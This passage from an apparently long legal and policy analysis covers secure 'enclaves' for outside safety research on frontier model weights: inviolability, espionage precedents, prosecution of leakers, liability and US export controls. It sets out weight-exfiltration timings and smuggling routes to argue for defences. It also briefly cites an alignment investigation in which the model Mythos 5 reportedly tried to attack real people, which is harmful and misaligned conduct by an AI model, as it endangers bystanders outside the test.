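If the researchers access the model remotely, the weights stay on the developer's servers and under its control. The body's inviolability doesn't cover the weights, and a court order served on the developer in its home country could reach them. The body would still hold whatever it stored itself, such as the researchers' notes and saved activations.

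A model the researchers had fine-tuned on the developer's servers would be a borderline case. Because the researchers could change and delete it, it might count as the body's document under Raab-Gray and Marelli's test. But the developer could still switch it off, and a court in the developer's home state would probably side with the developer as the owner of the servers.

The UN itself isn't sure how far its protection extends online. In a review of cloud computing, its Joint Inspection Unit considered data held by outside providers and took the view that digital data are UN assets and should be immune wherever they are (JIU, 2019). The UN organizations replied that the issue was still uncertain because it had not been broadly tested.

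Better drafting could settle some of this. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg covers data that the ICRC uses as well as data it holds or owns. It also covers rented equipment, including servers, cables and private network connections. Article 7 of the University of Nottingham's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court* protects documents "in whatever form" and material on its way to or from the court, which would help a courier carrying drives. An enclave's host agreement should name model weights and state that the developer's keys don't affect their status. But the agreement would bind only the states that signed it, so a promise from Luxembourg to protect data that the body "uses" would not apply at a data centre in Virginia.

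### Spies in The Hague and Addis Ababa

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that any state, whether the host, another member or an outsider, breaks international law if it hacks an organization's protected systems. States hack these systems anyway. In 2020, according to the Lieber Institute article, reports emerged that someone had hacked dozens of UN servers, including some used by its human rights offices.

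In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hire car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organization's Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and a reported chemical attack in Syria. Dutch military intelligence caught the officers on 13 April and, as they were travelling on diplomatic passports, put them on a plane to Moscow. Russia denied that they had been spying.

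The OPCW's inviolability did not stop the Russians, because they never had to enter the building. The Dutch intelligence service stopped them, and it could act at once because the car holding their equipment was on ordinary Dutch territory. If the equipment had been in an OPCW office, the Dutch would have needed the organization's consent to enter and seize it. An enclave therefore needs a host with a capable intelligence service, even though the developer may fear that service. It also needs an agreement about who watches the streets and hotels outside.

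The African Union's experience was worse, if the reports are true. China paid for and built the organization's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported, citing unnamed sources at the organization, that the building's servers had been sending data to Shanghai every night between midnight and two in the morning. The transfers had allegedly gone on for five years before technicians noticed them. China and the head of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, both denied the report. No public investigation has settled the matter.

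Ethiopia, the host, wasn't accused of anything, and no foreign official had to break in. If the account is right, the building had the weakness from the start. The founders of an enclave would therefore want to know who laid the cables and installed the servers, as well as who could enter.

The speed of the external line is also a risk. Copying a 70-billion-weight model by hand would take centuries, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it out of the building in about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion weights would take around four and a half hours, which could be split into transfers of up to two hours over three nights. A strict limit on outgoing data would slow such a theft far more than any treaty clause. Having no external line would be safer still, but the researchers could then study only a model stored on site.

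### Power and network

A host can also stop an enclave's work without entering it, by cutting off the electricity its servers need. In September 2009 the de facto government of Honduras made life very unpleasant inside the Brazilian embassy, where the ousted president had taken refuge, by cutting off its power and water.

Deliberately cutting off an international organization's power would arguably be an "interference" with its property under section 3. An outage caused by a storm or a power company's bankruptcy would not be, though the organization would still lose power. The 1947 agreement on the UN's New York headquarters sensibly requires the American authorities, if public services fail, to treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. An enclave could ask for the same commitment and also buy generators.

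The network connection is harder to secure if the model stays with the developer. The developer can switch off the connection, which a generator can't replace, and isn't bound by a host agreement it hasn't signed.

### Searching after a leak

Inviolability harms the developer most when the developer suspects a theft, because the police can't search without the body's consent and the developer has no right to search at all. While the police wait for consent, a thief would have time to wipe a drive. The body might refuse for a good reason, since the same computers hold the researchers' notes, perhaps about faults that the developer would like to hide. It might also refuse to avoid embarrassment or to protect one of its own staff.

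Kaiser describes the risk of a "catch-22" in organizations' cooperation with national authorities and thinks it is largely up to the organizations to limit it. She also expects police and prosecutors to respect the protection of archives. For an enclave, the obvious first step is to search people as they leave. Inviolability restrains only the host, so the organization's own guards can check everyone at the door, including the director.

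These searches have to be thorough because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for seven copies of a 70-billion-weight model. Guards with scanners could still miss one, so the computers must also have no usable ports. Searches at the door also would not stop a thief from sending a model out over the network.

Visitors' legal status also affects whether their bags can be searched. Under section 22 of the United Nations convention, experts on UN missions have inviolable papers, and the authorities may not seize their personal baggage. Those protections are meant to work against governments, but a visitor who had them might refuse to open her bag for the guards, and the host's police would have trouble searching it outside. An enclave could avoid this by giving visiting researchers no such status and making consent to exit searches a condition of the badge. If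 someone refused at the door, the guards could keep the bag and call the police to wait outside.

The host agreement could include advance consent for officials to enter if there are signs of a leak that the door search missed, such as the developer finding its weights on sale or the logs showing a large unexplained transfer. An independent examiner, with police officers and a member of the body's staff, could then enter within a day, copy the drives and access logs, and seal the copies. The examiner would look for stolen weights without reading the research notes. This may be difficult because an encrypted copy of a model looks like random data, so somebody would have to account for every large file.

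ITER already gives this kind of consent when it agrees on its yearly programme of French safety inspections. An enclave's consent belongs in the host agreement, not only in a contract with the developer. If the director broke a contract by turning the police away, the developer might win damages months later, whereas a clause in the host agreement could let the police enter even if the director objected on the day.

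A host could abuse such a clause by inventing a leak to gain access to the model. The agreement should also require a request from the developer, and the examiner should come from a third country. These conditions would protect the developer from the host, but they would protect foreign researchers less if the host was also the developer's home state, because the developer and the government might both want to see the researchers' findings.

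## Which law applies to a leak, and who can prosecute

Even if the police get into the enclave and identify the thief, some state still has to put her on trial. Suppose a Brazilian researcher spends three months in an enclave that holds an American developer's model. Over several evenings, she smuggles out about a tenth of the weights and gives them to an intelligence officer from a fourth country. Who can prosecute her depends a good deal on where the enclave is and whether she left the host country before anyone noticed the theft.

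### Theft and economic espionage

Under American law, it doesn't help a leaker much that a tenth of a model won't run. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it is valuable because others don't have it. Unreleased weights should qualify, and a large part of them probably does too. The law also punishes attempts to steal trade secrets.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. For espionage, they must show that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government, or a body acting for one, would benefit. Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison and each count of espionage up to 15, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google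 engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

That article concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence.

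In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies concerned September and October 2023, after he had finished uploading the files in April. Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own laptop, but the judge doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

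Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

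The Brazilian researcher looks easier to convict of espionage because she dealt directly with an intelligence officer. But if she took the weights in March and found a buyer in September, her lawyer would make the same argument as Ding. Prosecutors would do well to charge both the copying and the handover, since the Act also covers delivering a trade secret.

### How far American law reaches

American criminal law usually applies only within the United States, but Congress has made a number of exceptions, as Doyle explains in *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). One of them, section 1837 in the United States Code, *Applicability to conduct outside the United States* (2018), extends both trade-secret offences to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, a permanent resident or an American organization, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of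 the offense" in the United States.

The researcher is Brazilian, so if the enclave is abroad, American prosecutors need an act in the United States. They may have one if the enclave connects to the developer's servers in California, because her commands made those servers send out the weights. They may not have one if the developer shipped a copy overseas months earlier for legitimate research, since the shipment wasn't part of her crime. A developer that stores its weights in a foreign enclave therefore loses some of the protection of its home country's criminal law. It would probably keep that protection if the enclave connected remotely to weights stored at home.

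Courts have read the second condition broadly, at least in civil cases. The Chinese radio maker Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought Motorola's secrets with them. An American appeals court held in 2024 that Hytera had furthered the theft in the United States by promoting its radios at trade shows there, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* describes. An intelligence service that kept the weights for its own use would have no product to promote, so prosecutors would have to find some other act in the United States.

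Prosecutors could also consider other charges, such as export-control offences. The main federal computer-crime statute may be of limited use, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who misuses files she is allowed to open doesn't "exceed authorized access". A white-box researcher is allowed to open the weights.

### If the leak happens on the developer's premises

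In San Francisco, almost everything falls under one country's jurisdiction. The FBI investigates using the developer's logs, arrests the researcher at her flat or the airport, and passes the case to the prosecutors who tried Ding. The developer can sue her for breach of contract and for taking its trade secrets. In extraordinary cases, it can also ask a federal judge to have the copy seized before she learns of the lawsuit.

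A visitor may also obtain secrets that were never in the enclave. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

The case stalls if she flies home first, because Brazil's constitution bars the extradition of native-born citizens. Brazil could try her itself, but its trade-secret offence carries at most a year in prison, which may be too little for its courts to take up an offence committed abroad. American prosecutors would have to wait for her to travel, which sometimes works. Belgium arrested the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets. He went home in a prisoner exchange two years after he was sentenced.

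American courts would almost certainly treat the government that received the weights as immune. Even a state-owned company can delay a prosecution for years. In 2012 the Justice Department charged China's Pangang Group with obtaining DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The company spent years disputing whether it had properly received the summons, and then claimed immunity, which an appeals court twice rejected. The trial opened on 7 July 2026, and the department dropped the case six days later without explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Walter Liew, the California engineer who had supplied the method, was within the reach of American courts and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

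The United States now also uses sanctions against recipients it can't bring to court. In February 2026 it imposed the first sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual-property theft, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026). In October it added Ding's company and four others, ABC News reported. Sanctions can hurt a start-up that needs foreign customers, but they would do little to an intelligence service.

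### If the leak happens on a government site

At Los Alamos, prosecutors could use all the same laws, and could also use the government's secrecy laws if it had classified the material. The differences are greater on a British government site. The police can search the building, with help from the security service, and arrest the researcher. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to charge her under the National Security Act 2023.

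Section 2 of that Act fits her case well. Anyone who takes or discloses a trade secret without authority for a foreign power faces up to 14 years in prison. Section 1 carries a life sentence but covers only information that Britain restricts to protect its own safety or interests. Under Section 1, prosecutors would have to show that an American company's model fell into that category and that the researcher knew, or should have known, that her purpose would harm Britain.

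If the researcher sold the weights to a private company, British prosecutors, unlike American ones, could not charge theft and would have to rely on fraud or computer misuse. Section 2 applies only if there is a link to a foreign power, and English courts don't treat information as property that can be stolen. *Oxford v Moss* (1978) held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. Ding was guilty of theft in California without any proven link to China's government, so he might have been harder to convict in Britain.

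The developer can sue the researcher in an English court for breach of confidence and get an emergency order forbidding use of the copy. The United States can request her extradition only if American law applied to what she did.

Britain's own interests are the likely obstacle to a prosecution. The Attorney General is a member of the government, which may prefer to avoid a public trial about a failure in its security. If the buyer was an ally, the government might quietly send her home. The developer can protest through the American embassy, but it can't make Britain prosecute.

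### If the leak happens in international premises

If the enclave were in Geneva, in a building that belongs to an international body, Swiss criminal law would still apply inside. Under Article 273 of the Swiss criminal code, passing business secrets to foreign states or companies is normally punishable by up to three years in prison, and by more in serious cases. Swiss courts have required the secret to have some connection with Switzerland, so a leaker's lawyer would argue that a model from California has none. Swiss legislation should settle that point before the model arrives.

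Switzerland has already had a similar case. Hervé Falciani, who worked on computer systems at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, copied client records and left for France, where the authorities used them to look for tax evaders. In 2015 a Swiss court sentenced him in his absence to five years in prison under Article 273. Switzerland never got him back, because France doesn't extradite its own citizens there and Spain twice refused to extradite him when he was in Spain.

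The Swiss police would need the body's consent to enter the enclave, and the inviolability of its archives might keep the best evidence out of court. Whether they could arrest the researcher on the street depends on her status. The United Nations convention of 1946 treats people differently according to why they are there:

- Staff are immune under section 18 only for what they say and do in their official capacity. The police can arrest them for anything else.
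- Experts on mission, who work for the organization temporarily, have the same immunity for official acts. Section 22 also protects them from arrest and detention for as long as the mission lasts.
- Representatives of governments can't be arrested either while they are on duty. Section 16 counts the technical experts in a delegation as representatives, and only their own government can waive their immunity.

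A visiting researcher with an expert's status would thus be better protected from arrest than a permanent employee. A researcher attached to Brazil's delegation would have even more protection, because prosecutors would need Brazil's permission. Brazil would have a strong reason to refuse if it had bought the leaked material. If the enclave gives visitors neither status, the police can arrest them outside the enclave.

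The UN's immunities exist for the organization's benefit, so sections 20 and 23 give the Secretary-General "the right and the duty" to waive a staff member's or expert's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. But the Secretary-General decides whether both conditions are met, so a prosecutor has no easy way to enforce the duty.

### Who decides whether an act was official

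Waiver matters only if there is an immunity to waive. A thief may claim immunity on the grounds that she was doing her job, and the organization and the national court may disagree about whether she was. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, commented on certain Malaysian court cases in a magazine interview. Two companies sued him for defamation, claiming about $12 million each, and more lawsuits followed.

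The Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his UN mission. A judge in Kuala Lumpur treated the certificate as merely "an opinion" that did not bind her, and ordered him to file a defence. The International Court of Justice later found, by fourteen votes to one, that the convention's rules on experts applied to him (*Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur*, 1999).

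The International Court of Justice gave the Secretary-General a "pivotal role" in the decision. His finding creates a presumption, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. The government must pass the finding on to its courts, which must settle the immunity question quickly and before anything else in the case.

For an enclave, this gives the body's director considerable power. The prosecution can go ahead if she certifies that the researcher was stealing. But she could instead certify, perhaps to spare the body a scandal, that the copying was part of an approved experiment, and a Swiss court following the same approach would initially presume she was right. Evidence that the researcher had sold the copy to a spy would surely be compelling enough to overcome that presumption. An enclave outside the UN would not get this procedure automatically, so its host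 agreement should specify who decides and how a court can disagree.

### Could a theft count as an official act?

American judges faced a similar question several times during the Cold War, when the FBI caught Soviet employees of the UN spying. In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that one of these employees had no immunity because the offence he was charged with fell outside his UN functions. In *United States v. Egorov* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York likewise rejected a UN employee's claim to general immunity.

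Fifteen years later, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev argued instead that they were diplomats, because the Soviet Union had given them diplomatic rank before lending them to the UN. In *United States v. Enger* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey looked at what they did. One was a political affairs officer and the other organized staff training. Neither had ever served in a Soviet mission, and the State Department had no record of them as diplomats. The UN's legal counsel described their jobs to the court and added that they were on special leave with full pay.

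The researcher would therefore probably lose. She may have been working for a government when she sold the weights, but she wasn't working for the international body, and only the body's functions count. Convicting her may not keep her in prison, though, if her buyer has prisoners to trade. A court sentenced Enger and Chernyayev to 50 years each, but the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents in 1979. Egorov also went home in an exchange.

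Other leaks are harder to classify. A staff researcher who publishes a paper that unintentionally reveals how the developer trained its model would probably be immune, because publishing is part of her job, just as speaking about judges was part of Cumaraswamy's. If the director orders a backup copy of the weights, the copying is official even though it breaches the loan contract. An employee who takes a file to a regulator because she thinks the model is dangerous may believe she is serving the body's purpose better than her boss is. The host agreement could remove much of the doubt by stating that nobody acts officially when taking weights out of the building without written permission.

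### Two treaties for sharing jurisdiction

Several states may want to try the same researcher for a leak, or none may. NATO members faced competing claims of this kind when they began stationing troops in one another's countries. Under Article VII of their 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, both the sending state and the host can try a soldier if the act is a crime under both laws. The sending state has priority if the offence harmed only its own property, security or people, or if the soldier was on official duty. The host has priority in all other cases. A state with priority must give "sympathetic consideration" to the other state's request to waive it.

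If the enclave were in Britain, Brazil would be the sending state. Britain would have priority to prosecute, because the theft harmed an American company and wasn't part of the researcher's duties. This is sensible because Britain would have the evidence, the witnesses and probably the suspect. The article also requires the states to help each other with arrests and evidence. But it would leave the United States out of the order of priority, since it neither hosted the enclave nor sent the researcher. An enclave treaty could add the developer's home state, and perhaps let it prosecute first when its company is the only victim. Congress might still have to widen section 1837, because the United States couldn't use that priority if its law didn't cover the act.

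The official-duty rule can cause resentment in the host country. In February 1998 an American military jet flying too low in the Italian Alps cut a cable-car line and killed 20 people. Italian prosecutors wanted to try the crew, but the flight was official duty, so the case went to the United States, where a military jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. If a host agreed to a similar rule for an enclave, another country might acquit someone accused of a leak that happened on the host's soil.

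The partners in the International Space Station base criminal jurisdiction on nationality instead. Under Article 22 of their 1998 agreement, each state may prosecute its own citizens for what they do on board. If the misconduct endangers another partner's citizen, or happens in or damages another partner's part of the station, that partner can ask to consult the suspect's state, and may then prosecute if, within 90 days, the suspect's state either agrees or fails to give an assurance that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors.

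Under this model, Brazil would get to prosecute first wherever the enclave was. The United States could ask for consultations, but if Brazil promised to send the case to its prosecutors, the United States would have to wait for a trial in which the trade-secret charge carried at most a year in prison. The result would be worse if Brazil had bought the weights, because it could make that promise and then fail to pursue the case.

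The space station also has no host state, because no country owns orbit. Its partners base jurisdiction on nationality instead, which works for a small crew selected by governments. No case has really tested the rule. In 2019 an American astronaut was accused of accessing her estranged wife's bank account from orbit, but both women were American, and prosecutors later charged the accuser with lying. For an enclave, NATO's order of priority looks better, with the space station's 90-day deadline added so that the state with priority can't delay the case indefinitely.

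### Suing for the loss

A criminal trial may punish the researcher, but it won't compensate the developer for the loss of a frontier model. The researcher can't afford to, and the government that has the weights will claim immunity. That leaves the developer to seek compensation from the body that ran the enclave, which has a budget and a contract with the developer.

The developer and the body can choose in their contract which law governs claims between them. The developer would probably ask for California law, and the body for a more neutral law, such as England's. Their choice doesn't bind a company that later buys the weights, because that company never signed the contract. European courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. For a leaked model, that could be California, where the developer is based, or the country where the buyer undercut the developer. The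 parties' choice doesn't affect criminal law either.

The contract can also send disputes to arbitration. The hearings are private, so the developer doesn't have to describe its secrets in open court, and courts in more than 170 states will enforce an award under a 1958 convention. But arbitrators can't search a flat or order an arrest. Section 29 of the United Nations convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle contract disputes and disputes involving officials whose immunity it hasn't waived. An enclave's founding treaty needs to include a similar duty.

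If the body offers no arbitration, the developer's chances depend on which court hears the case. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from Gujarat sued the World Bank's private-lending arm in Washington over a power plant it had financed. The US Supreme Court held that international organizations have the same immunity under US statute as foreign governments have today, so people can sue them over commercial activity connected with the United States unless a treaty gives the organization more protection.

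The farmers and fishermen still lost, because lower courts decided that the conduct their case was based on took place in India. A developer could face the same obstacle if it sued in California over careless guards in Geneva. Its case would be stronger if the body ran the enclave on one floor of the developer's own offices. The developer would still have to show that lending a model for safety research is a commercial activity.

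European courts instead consider whether the person suing an international organization has another reasonable way to protect their rights. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through an outside firm and wanted German courts to recognize them as the agency's employees. The German courts upheld the agency's immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) the European Court of Human Rights agreed, partly because the two men had reasonable alternatives, including the agency's own appeals board. Some courts have since refused immunity to organizations that offered no adequate alternative. A body that wants to keep its immunity in Europe therefore has an interest in offering the developer arbitration.

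### The chemical weapons treaty's procedure

The OPCW sends inspectors into commercial chemical plants, so the governments that wrote its treaty expected companies to worry about trade secrets. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires every OPCW employee to sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The director-general must promptly investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach or if a member state alleges one. He must discipline staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases he may waive their immunity from prosecution.

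A dispute between a member state and the OPCW over a leak goes to a standing Confidentiality Commission, whose members come from all regions of the world. Because the commission already exists, the parties don't have to argue about how to set one up after a leak. It does not appear to have decided any disputes so far. That may mean the OPCW keeps secrets well, or that companies and governments deal with leaks more quietly.

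An enclave could copy most of this, but a developer whose main asset is a single file would object to two parts. Under the annex, the organization isn't liable for breaches by its staff. The commission also hears cases only from states and the organization, so a chemical company has to persuade its government to bring one. The developer should itself be able to start an investigation and bring a claim before the commission.

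The annex also says the director-general "may" waive immunity, which is weaker than the UN's duty to waive it. OPCW inspectors see parts of many plants, and one leak seldom ruins a company. For model weights, however, the treaty should require a waiver once the investigation finds good evidence of theft.

### What money can do once the weights are out

Courts can award large damages. The American appeals court that ruled against Hytera upheld $407 million, according to *7th Circ. Motorola Ruling Raises Stakes Of DTSA Litigation* (Collings, Mendell and Fox, 2024). But Hytera had products and revenue, and a court can order such a company to stop selling. If a foreign government has the weights, there may be no sales to stop or bank account to seize.

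Payment also does not stop a thief from removing the model's safety training and using the model for any purpose, a danger that Thiergart (2025) raised in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres. The developer would receive the damages, while people attacked with the model would probably get nothing.

The parties would also struggle to agree on compensation. If a tenth of the weights leaked, the developer might claim the whole cost of training, and the body would reply that a tenth is worthless without the rest. A fixed sum in the contract would avoid that argument, and insurance or a guarantee from the member states could back it. The sum would have to be far below the value of a frontier model, because few governments would accept an open-ended liability to an American company for the sake of a research laboratory.

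Even a modest sum would give the body a reason to pay for good guards. It might also discourage the body from reporting a suspected leak, and silence could do more harm than poor guarding. The researcher needed several evenings to take her tenth, and if someone had raised the alarm after the first evening, the buyer would have had a small and probably useless fragment. The OPCW's rule against liability at least removes the financial motive for hiding a leak. A contract could keep some of that benefit by charging the body much less for any leak it reports within a few hours of discovery.

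## Home-state controls that follow the model

A developer's home state can control who may see a model, which lets it act much earlier than prosecutors, who act after the weights have gone. These controls attach to the company, the technology and the nationality of the person seeing the model, so moving the enclave changes little. In June 2026 the United States used such controls to bar all foreign nationals worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing two Anthropic models.

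### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting exports of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model it was built on. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities and was available only to selected partners, and Anthropic had added safeguards to keep Fable 5's users away from those abilities. After the letter, the company needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to a foreign person, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export.

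Anthropic could not quickly tell its American users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials had apparently learned of it, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

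Anthropic played the discovery down. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any such technique. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government didn't publish its evidence or the letter at the time, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the danger justified the order.

### The legal grounds

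Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

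Lawyers call the private notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never used one this broadly. This letter extended a rule about Russian and Chinese spies to people such as a Canadian programmer.

The main objection concerns remote access. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that the department didn't already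 have that power. That seems a fair reading, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about an existing power.

Unfortunately for an enclave, this objection helps a chatbot's customers much more than white-box researchers. A customer sees only the model's answers, but a researcher who reads weights and activations is inspecting the technology itself. Even under the old opinions, Commerce could plausibly have called that inspection an export.

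The American company Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government after its software developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It had few other arguments because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies. No ruling seems to have been reported. The order ended a week after the company sued, which may have left the judge little to decide.

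### From orders to requests

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Four days later he withdrew the whole order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

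Since then, the government has mostly made requests rather than issued orders. Even before the order ended, it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. That was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their most sensitive models. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

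In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the request became public. The official who defended the request described it as the policy for every new frontier model. The administration dropped that policy within three weeks.

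A request is harder to challenge than an order because there is no legal document to put before a judge. It also works well on companies that want government contracts and know what happened in June.

### What happened to the allied institutes

In April 2026, the British institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access to the first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At Anthropic's invitation, it had also attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order made no exception for the institute, although its staff were looking for the kind of flaw that had alarmed the US government.

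It isn't publicly clear what the institute could still use between 12 and 30 June, but any loss of access was short, because the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes that testing, during which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to the agency on 2 June. But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* dates the start of the agency's testing to September, after months of talks. ENISA probably had an offer in June but no working connection until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have.

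The safety institutes of several countries met in Seoul that summer. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, said the restrictions had unsettled them (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates asked the US government for earlier access to the relevant information before it took such steps again, a request for a warning, which is much less than a right of access.

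### Deemed exports at each site

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A conversation in California can therefore count as an export to Brazil, and so can letting a Brazilian look at the technology if she learns it by looking. Permanent residents of the United States and refugees there don't count as foreign persons, so the rule wouldn't restrict a Brazilian with a green card from working in the enclave.

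Whether the release needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. In January 2025 Commerce added the weights of the most capable closed models to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It never enforced the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of December, an American developer can probably show its weights to most foreign researchers without a licence, unless the researcher or the intended use is barred on other grounds, though Commerce can impose a new licence requirement by sending another letter at any time.

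If it did, the effect on the researchers would be much the same at every site:

- In the developer's building in San Francisco, the weights never leave the country, so only the visitors' nationality matters. An order like June's would stop every foreign visitor at the door. It would also stop the developer's foreign engineers, who may be the people running the room.
- On a British government site that holds a copy, the developer needs permission to send the weights to Britain. Showing them there to a Brazilian is then normally a "deemed reexport" to Brazil, which may need separate permission. A British researcher might be allowed in while her Brazilian colleague waits.
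- In international premises in Geneva, the same rules apply to each researcher. The Swiss promise not to enter the building makes no difference, because the United States would enforce the rules against the developer at home. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

If the enclave in Britain or Geneva connects to servers in California, no copy of the model crosses the border, but the researchers still see the technology, so the developer would have to treat each session as a possible export.

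The regulations normally don't treat sending or storing properly encrypted technology as an export, as long as it stays encrypted all the way to the intended recipient and isn't stored in countries such as Russia or China. A developer could therefore fly encrypted drives to Geneva and apply afterwards for the licence it would need to hand over the key.

European Union export law mostly applies when technology leaves the Union, and has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A French developer could therefore show its model to a Brazilian in Paris more easily than an American developer could in San Francisco. American law might still cover the French model, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covered some weights produced abroad in facilities that depended on American technology. Nearly every frontier developer outside China trains on chips that depend on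 American technology, and a future administration could write a similar clause.

Export controls also apply to the enclave's chips. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to countries in several older restricted groups, which include Saudi Arabia. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement for the first five countries, provided the exporter files reports. An American developer could therefore install the chips in its own Singapore office without a licence, while an international body would have to apply for one to install the same chips in its own building.

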